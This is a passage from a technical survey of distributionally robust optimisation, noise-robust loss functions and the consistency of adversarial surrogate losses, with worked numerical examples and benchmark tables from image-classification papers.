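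An unstructured objective such as CVaR has no such restriction, and the difference is large when some labels are wrong. Suppose that in a data set of 10,000 images, 100 come from a new scanner and have a loss of 0.9 each. Another 100, from the old scanner, have wrong labels and a loss of 3 each. The other 9,800 have a loss of 0.2 each.

| Objective | Value | Weight on new scanner | Weight on wrong labels |
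|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.235 | 1% | 1% |
| Positive tilt, t = 1 | 0.352 | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 3.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Group DRO by scanner | 0.9 | 100% | 0% |

Group DRO trains on the new scanner's images because the old scanner's average loss is only 0.228, even with the mislabeled images included. CVaR at ρ = 0.01 trains only on the mislabeled images.

On the other hand, group DRO protects only the groups that someone has identified and recorded, while CVaR also covers unknown ones. If a group makes up at least a fraction ρ of the data, averaging over it gives its members at most 1/ρ times their ordinary weight. The cap allows this, so the group's average loss cannot exceed CVaR at ρ. This guarantee can be very loose for small groups, as the value of 3.0 in the example shows.

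The worst-group objective depends only on the group with the highest loss. If blurred images keep one group's loss above 0.5 for any setting of the model's parameters, another group's loss can rise from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the objective. A designer who cares about both groups has to add the average loss as a second term.

### Moving the examples

Distributions in KL and chi-squared sets can't put weight on an input that never occurs in the reference data. Defining the set with the *Wasserstein distance* removes this restriction. This distance is the lowest average cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other, where c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z. To keep labels fixed, a designer sets the cost of changing a label to infinity.

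Suppose the adversary may spend at most r on average. For any price γ ≥ 0 on movement, the loss at the moved examples satisfies

E[ℓ(z)] ≤ E[ℓ(z)] + γ(r − E[c(z, z₀)]) ≤ γr + E[max over z of (ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀))]

The first step holds because the adversary stays within budget, and the second lets every example move to the point that maximizes the loss minus γ times the cost of moving there. By the duality theorem, if the loss and cost functions are continuous, the smallest such bound over γ equals the worst case.

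Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix γ in advance and minimise the average, over training examples z₀, of the maximum over z of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀). Training in this *penalty form* alternates between changing an example to increase ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) and updating the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed example.

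In one dimension, take the loss ½z² and the cost ½(z − z₀)². With γ = 2, the worst point is z = 2z₀, so an example at 0.1 moves by 0.1 and an example at 1 moves by 1. Adversarial training would let both move equally far, while here the adversary moves examples farther where the loss is steeper. If these two examples are the whole data set, their average transport cost is about 0.25. This is the radius r that corresponds to γ = 2, and a designer who fixes γ learns it only after the worst points have been found.

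If γ is 1 or less in this example, the loss grows at least as fast as the cost and the adversary can gain without limit. More generally, when γ exceeds the largest curvature of the loss, the inner problem is strongly concave and gradient ascent finds its true maximum. This is an advantage over PGD, which may miss the worst input, but it requires a small radius and a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

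### When Wasserstein DRO becomes a norm penalty

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far examples must move, on average, to turn one data distribution into another. If K is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, moving examples by an average of r can raise the average loss by at most rK. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case is exactly the original average loss plus rK when the loss is convex and examples may move anywhere.

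For a linear classifier with logistic loss, K is the dual norm of the weights, so the objective is the ordinary average loss plus r‖w‖\*. Adversarial training uses the same norm but subtracts it from the margin before computing the loss. With the earlier weights w = (3, 4), an l∞ distance and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 in both cases:

| Clean margin of every example | Ordinary loss | Adversarial training | 1-Wasserstein DRO |
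|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.554 | 1.013 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.707 |

Large margins give no protection against the 1-Wasserstein adversary, because it can concentrate its budget on a few examples. For instance, it could move one example in a thousand by a distance of 100, which cuts that example's margin by 700 and raises the average loss to about 0.70. The loss approaches its worst case as the adversary moves a smaller and smaller share of the data farther and farther.

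In a deep network the formula is only an upper bound. Computing K can also be NP-hard, even for some convex losses.

The 2-Wasserstein distance discourages such long moves because it uses squared distances. For smooth losses and a small radius r, it adds to the average loss about r times the root-mean-square size of the loss gradient, measured in the dual norm. This penalises slopes near the data instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

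### When it becomes adversarial training

The ∞-Wasserstein distance limits how far any part of the data may move. With a radius of r, the average loss is highest when each example moves, independently of the others, to the worst point within r of it. This worst-case average is exactly the objective of adversarial training. PGD training is therefore a form of DRO, but one in which no example can move farther than r, even if others move less.

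*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result through its choice of cost function. The cost of moving an example is the distance moved if the example stays within a ball of radius ε, and infinite otherwise. The average cost can be at most ε. Since moving any example to its worst permitted point has a cost of at most ε, the limit on the average never restricts the adversary.

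The stability term in TRADES compares the altered input with the original, but a DRO loss normally contains only the altered input. Bui and colleagues therefore represent each example as a triple (x, x, y) and put an infinite penalty on changing the second copy of x or the label y, so the loss can compare the altered copy with the original. MART fits the same framework with a slight change to its attack.

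A further change replaces the hard boundary with a steep penalty on examples that leave the ball. During training, the weight on the movement penalty rises if the average penalty exceeds ε and falls otherwise. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 before and after this change.

| Method | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
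| MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |

The gains under AutoAttack are consistent but small. On handwritten digits, the relaxed version of TRADES kept 94.5% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.4, compared with 0.6% for the original. Both used a nominal radius of 0.3, but the relaxed version can train on examples beyond it, so a fairer comparison would also train the original at a larger radius. Bui and colleagues also tried Sinha and colleagues' method but could not get reasonable performance from it.

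### Implausible distributions and learned ambiguity sets

If the inputs in the linear example were pixel values between 0 and 1, an image moved by a distance of 100 could not exist. Restricting the adversary to valid pixel values would exclude it, but most valid combinations of pixels still look like noise. A model trained against such data may lose accuracy by guarding against cases that will never occur.

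Researchers disagree about which sets of distributions are realistic. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that sets based on KL and similar divergences leave out too many relevant distributions, and found more realistic worst cases with the Wasserstein distance in a numerical test. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) objects that Wasserstein sets may contain highly irrelevant distributions, and replaces the single limit on transport with several limits that a distribution must satisfy at once. Both criticisms can be true, because one set can omit likely shifts while another of similar size includes implausible ones.

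*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) uses a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to define which data distributions are plausible. The adversary adjusts the generator's parameters to produce data with a high loss, but the generator must still reconstruct the real data well. Wen and Yang prove that this requirement limits KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the real distribution and Q is the generator's.

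The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines whether Q can include data that P never produces. If Q takes 90% of its data from P and 10% from entirely new images, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.105, while KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite. A limit on KL(P ‖ Q) can therefore permit unseen data, but it would also permit 10% pure noise. The generator has to keep the images plausible, and it may fail to do so once the adversary has changed its parameters. Wen and Yang report that their method performs better on shifted data than earlier DRO methods based on generative models, in both series prediction and image classification.

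*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) learns the shape of a Wasserstein set. An ordinary set extends equally far in every direction, although the loss may rise in only a few. The method adjusts the penalty for moving probability in each direction. It looks for the set with the lowest worst-case loss among those that contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Since the true distribution is unknown, the method estimates this probability by resampling the data. The paper tests the method on portfolio selection and linear regression. The method relies on a convex reformulation of the DRO problem, which deep networks do not generally have.

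Gotoh and colleagues doubt that such a probability is the right target, because a set that contains the true distribution with 95% probability need not lead to good decisions on new data. They suggest solving the problem at many radii and plotting each solution's average loss against its sensitivity to a change in the distribution. The designer can then see how much the average loss rises with each gain in robustness, and choose the radius from that curve.

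## Losses that discount outliers and wrong labels

Distributionally robust training gives extra weight to examples with high losses, so if those examples are typing errors or wrong labels, it trains hardest on the mistakes. Statisticians usually use "robustness" to mean nearly the opposite, that a few bad training examples should barely change the model.

### How far one value can pull an estimate

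The *influence function* measures how far adding a tiny share of data at a given value shifts an estimate. For an estimate that minimises a sum of losses, the shift is proportional to the slope of the loss at the *residual* r, the difference between the value and the prediction. The same slope determines how strongly the example pulls on the prediction in gradient descent. The squared error ½r² has slope r, so a value's influence grows without limit as it moves away from the prediction.

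In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that caps the pull at a chosen number c:

½r² if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − ½c² otherwise

With c = 1 and the earlier values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, each zero pulls a prediction m between 0 and 1 down by m, the 1 pulls it up by 1 − m, and the 9 pulls it up by only 1. These pulls balance when 3m = (1 − m) + 1, so m = 0.5. If the 9 becomes 99, m is still 0.5.

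With Huber's loss, the pull of an outlier never falls, however absurd the value. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, put several well-known losses, including ones whose pull does fall, into one formula:

(|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

The scale c sets where a residual starts to count as large, and the shape α sets how the loss treats residuals beyond that point. The formula is undefined at α = 2 and α = 0, so the loss at those values is defined as the formula's limit. The table uses c = 1, and its last two columns give the constant with the lowest total loss for the five values.

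| Loss | α | Loss at r = 10 | Pull at r = 1 | Pull at r = 10 | Best constant with 9 | Best constant with 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Charbonnier | 1 | 9.05 | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Cauchy | 0 | 3.93 | 0.67 | 0.196 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Geman-McClure | −2 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Welsch | −∞ | 1 | 0.61 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As α decreases, the pull of a small residual hardly changes, while the pull of a residual of 10 almost vanishes. Charbonnier loss, the α = 1 case, is a smooth variant of Huber loss. Below α = 1 the pull is *redescending*, meaning that it eventually shrinks as the residual grows. This is why moving the outlier from 9 to 99 brings the Cauchy estimate closer to the other values. Barron describes the family as running from the mean, through something like the median, to a local mode, where values cluster.

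Redescending losses can have several local minima. If one of the five values is 99, gradient descent on the Cauchy loss that starts at 99 stops near 98.9, because the other four values are far enough away to be discounted as outliers. One remedy is to start with an α that makes the loss convex and gradually lower α during training.

Training cannot choose α by minimising this loss, since lowering α never increases it. Barron therefore turns the loss into a probability distribution, so that a lower α reduces the penalty for large residuals but increases it for small ones. He tested this on a network that generates images of faces, with a separate α for every output. On a standard lower bound for the log-likelihood, where higher is better, the adaptive loss scored 10,240 on raw pixels, against 8,662 for a normal distribution and 10,177 for Student's t-distribution, which also adapts. With a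 wavelet representation of the images, Student's t scored slightly higher. *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation* (2026) uses this family of losses to track a system's state from unreliable measurements.

*A Power Transform* (Barron, 2025) extends the family and links it to repeated weighted averaging. Each value gets a weight equal to its pull divided by its residual, and the weighted mean becomes the next estimate. For Cauchy loss with c = 1, the weight is 2/(2 + r²). Starting at 2, the mean of the five values, the estimate moves to 0.60, 0.34 and 0.29, and converges to 0.28.

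### Generalised cross-entropy

In classification, the counterpart of a large residual is a label to which the model gives a low probability p. Cross-entropy, −ln p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss 1 − p never exceeds 1. It is half the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's probabilities and the label, as the literature defines it. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, connect the two with a parameter q between 0 and 1:

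(1 − p^q)/q

At q = 1 this is 1 − p. For small q, p^q = e^(q ln p) is close to 1 + q ln p, so the loss approaches −ln p. Its gradient is

−p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q · (−∇p/p)

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy gradient, which generalised cross-entropy multiplies by p^q for each example. The next table shows p^q(1 − p), the size of the resulting gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the labelled class.

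| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

Cross-entropy pulls hardest on the labels that the model finds least plausible. For q above zero the pull is redescending, as with Cauchy loss.

*Alpha-loss*, from Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, is

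(α/(α − 1)) · (1 − p^(1 − 1/α))

where this α is unrelated to Barron's. Setting q = 1 − 1/α makes α/(α − 1) equal to 1/q, so for α above 1 the two losses are identical, and q = 0.7 corresponds to α = 3.33. Alpha-loss also allows α below 1, where the pull of an implausible label is even stronger than under cross-entropy.

Sypherd and colleagues prove that the population minimiser gives each class a probability proportional to its true probability raised to the power α. If the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, it gives the likelier class 60% at α = 0.5, 70% at α = 1, 84% at α = 2 and 94% at α = 3.33. The predicted class is the same for every α, but the predicted probabilities are wrong unless α = 1, which matters to anyone who acts on them.

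### Symmetric losses and why they fit slowly

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which wrong labels don't change the best model at all. A loss is *symmetric* if, for any prediction, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose a fraction η of labels is wrong, with every wrong class equally likely. The proof takes three steps:

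1. The risk on noisy data is (1 − η) times the average loss on the true label, plus η/(k − 1) times the summed loss on the other labels.
2. By symmetry, that sum averages C − R, where R is the risk on clean data.
3. The noisy risk is therefore Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · R.

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the noisy risk is a constant plus 0.56 times the clean risk, so the same model minimises both. The minimiser stays the same as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong. When some classes are mislabelled more often than others, the proof also requires that the clean risk is zero, the loss is bounded, and the true label is more likely than any particular wrong one.

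The loss 1 − p is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is constant, because the probabilities sum to 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, but generalised cross-entropy comes close. With ten classes and q = 0.7, its sum over the labels always lies between 11.4 and 12.9.

The theorem only partly explains why 1 − p helps with wrong labels. In the ten-class example, an image that is certainly a cat has a 60% chance of the label "cat" and a 4.4% chance of each other label. The population minimiser of cross-entropy reproduces these probabilities and still ranks "cat" first, so a flexible model with unlimited data needs no special loss. On a finite data set, a large network can minimise both 1 − p and cross-entropy on the training data by memorising every wrong label. In practice, 1 − p probably helps because implausible labels affect training only weakly, which delays memorisation.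 Zhang and Sabuncu observed that networks trained with cross-entropy first learned useful patterns and then fitted the wrong labels, and that a larger q postponed the second stage.

The same small gradient also slows learning from correct labels. At the start of training on 100 classes, the model gives every label a probability p of about 0.01, so the gradient of 1 − p is a hundred times smaller than that of cross-entropy. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after 7 passes through the clean data. With MAE, accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes.

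Another way to make a loss symmetric is to subtract its average over all labels, as Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) do in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. Applied to cross-entropy, this leaves the average raw score minus the score of the labelled class, which they call the multi-class *unhinged* loss. Its gradient with respect to the scores has the same size for every example, so correctly classified examples keep counteracting the wrong labels. They prove that, apart from shifts and rescaling, it is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases as the labelled class's score rises. Because the unhinged loss has no lower limit, they normalise the scores. Their α-MAE loss mixes the unhinged loss with MAE.

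### Accuracy with wrong labels

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the table, "random" noise replaces 40% of labels with any other class, and "similar" noise flips labels to particular classes, such as cat to dog, at a rate of 40%. ANL-CE is a 2023 loss that combines a term for the given label with one for the other classes. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100.

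| Loss | Clean labels | Random noise | Similar noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | **93.5** / **77.3** | 69.7 / 47.8 | 75.4 / **45.5** |
| MAE | 88.8 / 16.7 | 84.3 / 7.3 | 58.7 / 5.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | **93.5** / 61.4 | 74.3 / 56.4 | 75.3 / 40.2 |
| ANL-CE | 91.7 / 70.7 | 87.3 / 61.8 | **77.6** / 45.4 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 / 74.0 | **88.2** / **65.9** | 77.0 / 42.0 |

When labels are corrupted at random, the newer losses score 14 to 18 points higher than cross-entropy, but they score 1 to 7 points lower when the labels are clean. When the wrong labels come from similar classes, the newer losses gain about two points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because a network assigns a fairly high probability to "dog" for a picture of a cat, so the wrong label still has a strong effect on training.

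The learning rate can matter more than the loss. When the researchers kept it constant until the last 5% of training, α-MAE's accuracy under similar noise on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, and cross-entropy's rose from 45.5% to 49.1%. Stopping training early can also provide part of the benefit of a robust loss. Zhang and Sabuncu's main results came from the training pass that did best on validation data. In those results, cross-entropy reached 81.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, against 87.1% for generalised cross-entropy.

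CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are more realistic tests because their labels come from human annotators, who make mistakes. The hardest version of CIFAR-10N keeps a wrong label whenever any of three annotators gave one. α-MAE reached 81.3% accuracy on that version and 59.4% on CIFAR-100N. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports 61.8% and 49.7% for cross-entropy. The α-MAE results come from a different paper, and training details may differ, but gaps of 19.5 and 9.7 points are too large to dismiss. Robust losses don't always help. On WebVision, a set of photographs labelled automatically from the web, generalised cross-entropy scored 59.4% and ordinary cross-entropy 61.2%, while a symmetrised version of the generalised loss reached 74.0%.

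### One tilt, two opposite goals

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, leave the loss on each example alone and combine the losses with the log-mean-exponential from the previous section:

(1/t) ln( average of e^(tℓ) )

There, the tilt t was positive and stressed high losses. A negative tilt discounts them. For the earlier losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0:

| t | Tilted loss | Weight on each 0.1 | Weight on 2.0 |
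|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.19 | 38% | 0.003% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 33% | 4.9% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 68% |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.007% | 99.97% |

As the tilt t goes to −∞, the objective approaches the smallest loss. Li and colleagues used both negative and positive values of t. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, a negative tilt gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 75.0% for generalised cross-entropy. An ideal method that knew which labels were clean reached 82.0%. With t = 50, a network learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s about as well as methods designed for rare classes did, with one digit making up as much as 99.5% of the data.

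Tilted losses can have the same minimiser as some of the other losses. If ℓ is cross-entropy, then e^(tℓ) = p^(−t). With t = −q, the tilted loss is −(1/q) times the logarithm of the average p^q, and generalised cross-entropy averages to (1 − average p^q)/q. Both fall whenever the average p^q rises, so the same model minimises both. Any difference in accuracy must come from the parameter value or the optimisation. Positive tilts likewise have the same minimiser as alpha-loss with α = 1/(1 + t). For the squared error ½r², a tilt of −1 has the same minimiser as Welsch loss with c = 1.

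### Neglected or corrupted

A loss of 2.0 may come from a patient in a group that the model fits poorly or from a patient whose record contains the wrong diagnosis. The designer wants a positive tilt in the first case and a negative tilt in the second. Suppose 1% of the images in a collection look like 7s but are labeled 9. They could show an unusual but correct way of writing a 9, or the labels could be an annotator's mistakes. The data and losses are the same under both explanations, so a rule based only on losses must treat the images the same way under both, and will be wrong under one.

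In the previous section's example of 10,000 images from two scanners, a tilt of −1 cuts the weight of the 100 wrong labels from 1% to 0.06%, but it also halves the weight of the 100 correctly labelled images from the new scanner. A tilt of +1 raises both weights, but raises the weight of the wrong labels far more.

Sypherd and colleagues found the same conflict with alpha-loss when they trained linear classifiers on two overlapping clusters of points. When they flipped 20% of the labels in one class, α = 4 came closest to the ideal boundary. When one class had only 2 of the 100 examples, α = 0.65 did best. A dataset with both problems therefore calls for a higher α to handle one and a lower α to handle the other. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes cross-entropy and focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, as the de facto standard for most classification, so common practice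 leans towards emphasizing hard examples.

Information other than the losses can distinguish wrong labels from a group the model handles poorly. If each image's scanner is known, a designer can use a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt across groups, as Li and colleagues propose for data with both problems. Suppose 30% of the old scanner's images have wrong labels and a loss of 3, and the rest have a loss of 0.2. The old scanner's average loss is 1.04, so group DRO would train on it and neglect the new scanner, whose loss is 0.9. With a tilt of −1 inside each group, the old scanner's loss drops to 0.53, and training focuses on the new scanner instead. This works only if wrong labels are a minority within each group.

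*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) trains a detector to flag suspicious labels in text data, then uses the language model GPT-4o to relabel the flagged examples. Because some of the new labels are also wrong, it trains on these examples with a noise-robust loss. This loss beat cross-entropy by 1 to 2 points in all 16 settings tested.

### Best cases and contaminated data

*Distributionally favourable optimisation*, which Jiang and Xie introduced in 2024, minimises the smallest risk over an ambiguity set instead of the largest. Hanselle and colleagues explain that this optimism makes sense when the data may contain errors that arose before training and that a nearby distribution would correct, whereas pessimism suits changes that come after training. With a KL set, the best case is a negative tilt. For the four losses above, the lowest average within a KL radius of 0.15 is 0.22, which the weights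 for t = −1 achieve.

Hanselle and colleagues used a search to choose the sign and strength of the tilt for CIFAR-10 networks tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images. When they chose the settings on the degraded images themselves, error was only slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 24.4% against 25.1%. When they chose the settings on clean images, error was higher, at 26.0%. The degraded images had correct labels, so these results are little evidence of how well a negative tilt handles wrong ones.

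Some training data contain errors and come from a distribution that will later shift. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a method for this situation should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

They show that an earlier proposal, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, fails the first check. As its radius shrinks to zero, it approaches a form of CVaR, which keeps the examples with the highest losses. If one of the four examples may be an outlier, that objective drops one with a loss of 0.1 and averages the rest to get 0.77, while an outlier-resistant method would drop the one with a loss of 2.0 and get 0.13. Another method, DORO, first discards the fraction of examples whose removal lowers the DRO risk most. They object that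 nobody has shown how to find DORO's minimiser efficiently, or even how to approximate it with a guarantee.

One method handles future distribution shift and training outliers separately. For linear models with suitable convex losses, 1-Wasserstein DRO adds a weight penalty that accounts for the future shift. This penalty doesn't depend on the data, so outliers can do harm only through the average loss. The algorithm therefore replaces the plain average in its updates with a robust estimate of the mean. Such an estimate is possible because outliers can shift the mean far only if they also increase the variance in some direction, which lets an algorithm detect them.

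If an adversary inspects the data and replaces a fraction ε of the examples with anything they choose, the method's excess worst-case risk is at most proportional to √ε, whatever the number of input dimensions. Four times as many bad examples therefore double the bound. The proof assumes that the clean inputs have limited variance, and it does not cover deep networks. The method also does not protect a genuine group that makes up less than a fraction ε of the data, because an adversary could have planted those examples.

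## When a changed objective leaves the model unchanged or misses its target

A designer who trains a model on a robustness objective assumes that a low training loss means few errors of the kind they care about, and that the model will differ from the one ordinary training would have produced. Either assumption can fail, even in very small problems.

### Consistency and calibration

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if, for every data distribution and every sequence of models, the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate risk does. *Calibration* is the same requirement at a single input, whose label is positive with some fixed probability. For margin losses in ordinary classification, the two are equivalent because a flexible model can choose its score at each input separately.

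This reasoning fails for worst-case error. The worst-case loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball around x, and the balls of nearby inputs overlap, so the best scores for one input may be bad for its neighbour. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that calibration for worst-case error is necessary for consistency but need not be sufficient. They also prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for worst-case error. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is therefore not consistent for worst-case error, although it is for ordinary error.

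The following example of what goes wrong simplifies one in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023), which adapted it from Meunier and colleagues. Suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1, a fair coin flip decides each label, and an attacker can move any input by up to 2, enough to turn it into any other input. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a worst-case error of 50%, the lowest possible.

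If a model's score is 1/n at x = 0 and −1/n everywhere else, the attacker can move any positive example to a point with a negative score, and any negative example to 0, where the score is positive. The model is therefore wrong on every example, with a loss of ln(1 + e^(1/n)) on each.

| n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case logistic loss | 1.313 | 0.744 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| Worst-case error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

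The lowest possible worst-case logistic loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. Training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to this value while the error stays at twice the lowest achievable error.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) explains that when the two labels are almost equally likely, a convex loss is lowest for scores near the decision boundary, where an attacker can most easily push them across.

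### Losses that pass the test

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition. If φ is continuous, never negative, never increasing and falls to zero for large margins, its worst-case version is consistent if and only if some score s satisfies

½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) < φ(0)

The left side is the average loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition requires a score that favors either label to have a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot meet it, because the average of its values at s and −s is at least its value at their midpoint, zero.

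The *ρ-margin loss* does meet this condition. It is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and is 0 for larger margins. The average of φ(ρ) and φ(−ρ) is therefore ½, which is less than φ(0) = 1. In the coin-flip example with ρ = 1, the misleading models have a loss of 1 on every example, while a constant score of 1 has an average loss of ½, so minimizing the loss favors the constant score.

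The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^s), is nonconvex but still not consistent. Its values at s and −s always average ½, including at s = 0. Shifting the curve to the right by 1 raises φ(0) to 0.73, while the average still approaches ½ for large scores. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses, which they had proposed, were consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed proved it. Frank and Niles-Weed also showed that, for the ρ-margin loss, the excess worst-case error is at most proportional to the excess surrogate risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* studies such rates.

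Some of the disagreement in this literature arose because several papers counted a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that no convex loss is then consistent, even without an attacker. With one input and a coin-flip label, a score of zero minimizes the average convex loss but counts as a 100% error. The example above avoids this dispute because none of its misleading scores is zero.

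### How much this matters for real networks

The example only works when the classes overlap. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero worst-case error, every margin loss calibrated for ordinary classification is also consistent for worst-case error. The image collections that Yang and colleagues measured have well-separated classes, so they may be close to this case.

However, the proof assumes a search over all possible functions. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) study restricted families of functions. They prove that, for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, no continuous margin loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. This contradicts a claim of consistency that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama had inferred from calibration.

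In one of their simulations, positive examples lie on a vertical line segment at a horizontal position of 0.109, negative examples lie on one at −0.109, and an attacker can move any point by 0.1. A vertical boundary classifies every point correctly under attack. But the positive segment extends upwards and the negative one downwards, so tilting the boundary gives most points a larger margin and leaves a few too close to it to withstand the attack. Minimizing four common losses, two of them calibrated, produced boundaries tilted by more than 75 degrees, with worst-case errors of 7.0% to 7.8%. A ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ reached zero error, because increasing a margin beyond ρ does not lower this loss.

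Poorly chosen surrogates are probably not the main reason that deep networks are so much less accurate under attack than on standard inputs, though Awasthi and colleagues suggest they may contribute. Yang and colleagues examined an adversarially trained network that correctly classified most attacked training images but fewer than half of the attacked test images. Minimising the surrogate had reduced the worst-case error on the training data, and most of the drop in accuracy came from poor generalisation to new images.

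### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, build a trainable loss on a consistent one. Suppose φ never increases and its slope is never steeper than μ. When an attack lowers the margin, the loss can then rise by at most μ times the drop, so for any ν ≥ μ

worst-case loss ≤ φ(clean margin) + ν · (clean margin − worst margin)

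The right side is the *smooth adversarial loss*. Like TRADES, it has one term for accuracy and one for stability. The bound can be loose. For the two-neuron network described earlier, which has a clean margin of 3 and a worst margin of 1, the logistic version of the bound with ν = 1 is 2.049, while the exact worst-case loss is 0.313.

With more than two classes, the first term sums φ over the differences between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score. The second term becomes ν times the largest change an attack can cause in the vector of these differences.

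They also construct a problem where TRADES fails. Positive examples lie at (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109), negative examples lie at the reflections of these points through the origin, and the attacker's radius is 0.1. The weight vector (0, −1) gives every point a margin of 0.109, which is larger than the radius, so no attack succeeds. TRADES instead produces a vector that points almost directly at the positive example farther from the origin. This raises the margins of the two far points to about 1 but lowers those of the two near points to about 0.01, so an attacker can cause the near points to be misclassified. If half the data are near points and λ = 1, the worst-case error is 50%.

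This failure depends on fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. If the weights could grow, the TRADES loss could approach zero only in directions that keep every margin above 0.1, so training would find a correct direction. The fixed length also makes the stability term of the smooth loss the same for every classifier. In this example, the smooth loss therefore selects the same classifier as the ρ-margin loss alone, and it succeeds because of the choice of ρ.

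In image experiments, Awasthi and colleagues compared their method with a carefully tuned version of TRADES, using the same architectures and an l∞ radius of 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data and network | Standard accuracy, TRADES → smooth loss | AutoAttack, TRADES → smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 84.33% → 86.07% | 55.19% → 55.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 85.21% → 86.71% | 56.70% → 57.13% |
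| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 85.34% → 86.63% | 57.05% → 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 60.56% → 62.25% | 29.93% → 30.63% |
| SVHN, 34 layers | 93.03% → 94.31% | 57.84% → 58.08% |

Standard accuracy improves by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The gains under AutoAttack are smaller, at 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the gain on SVHN is close to the size of the variation between runs. The gains under 40-step PGD, which was also used to choose the checkpoint, are 1.1 to 2.7 points.

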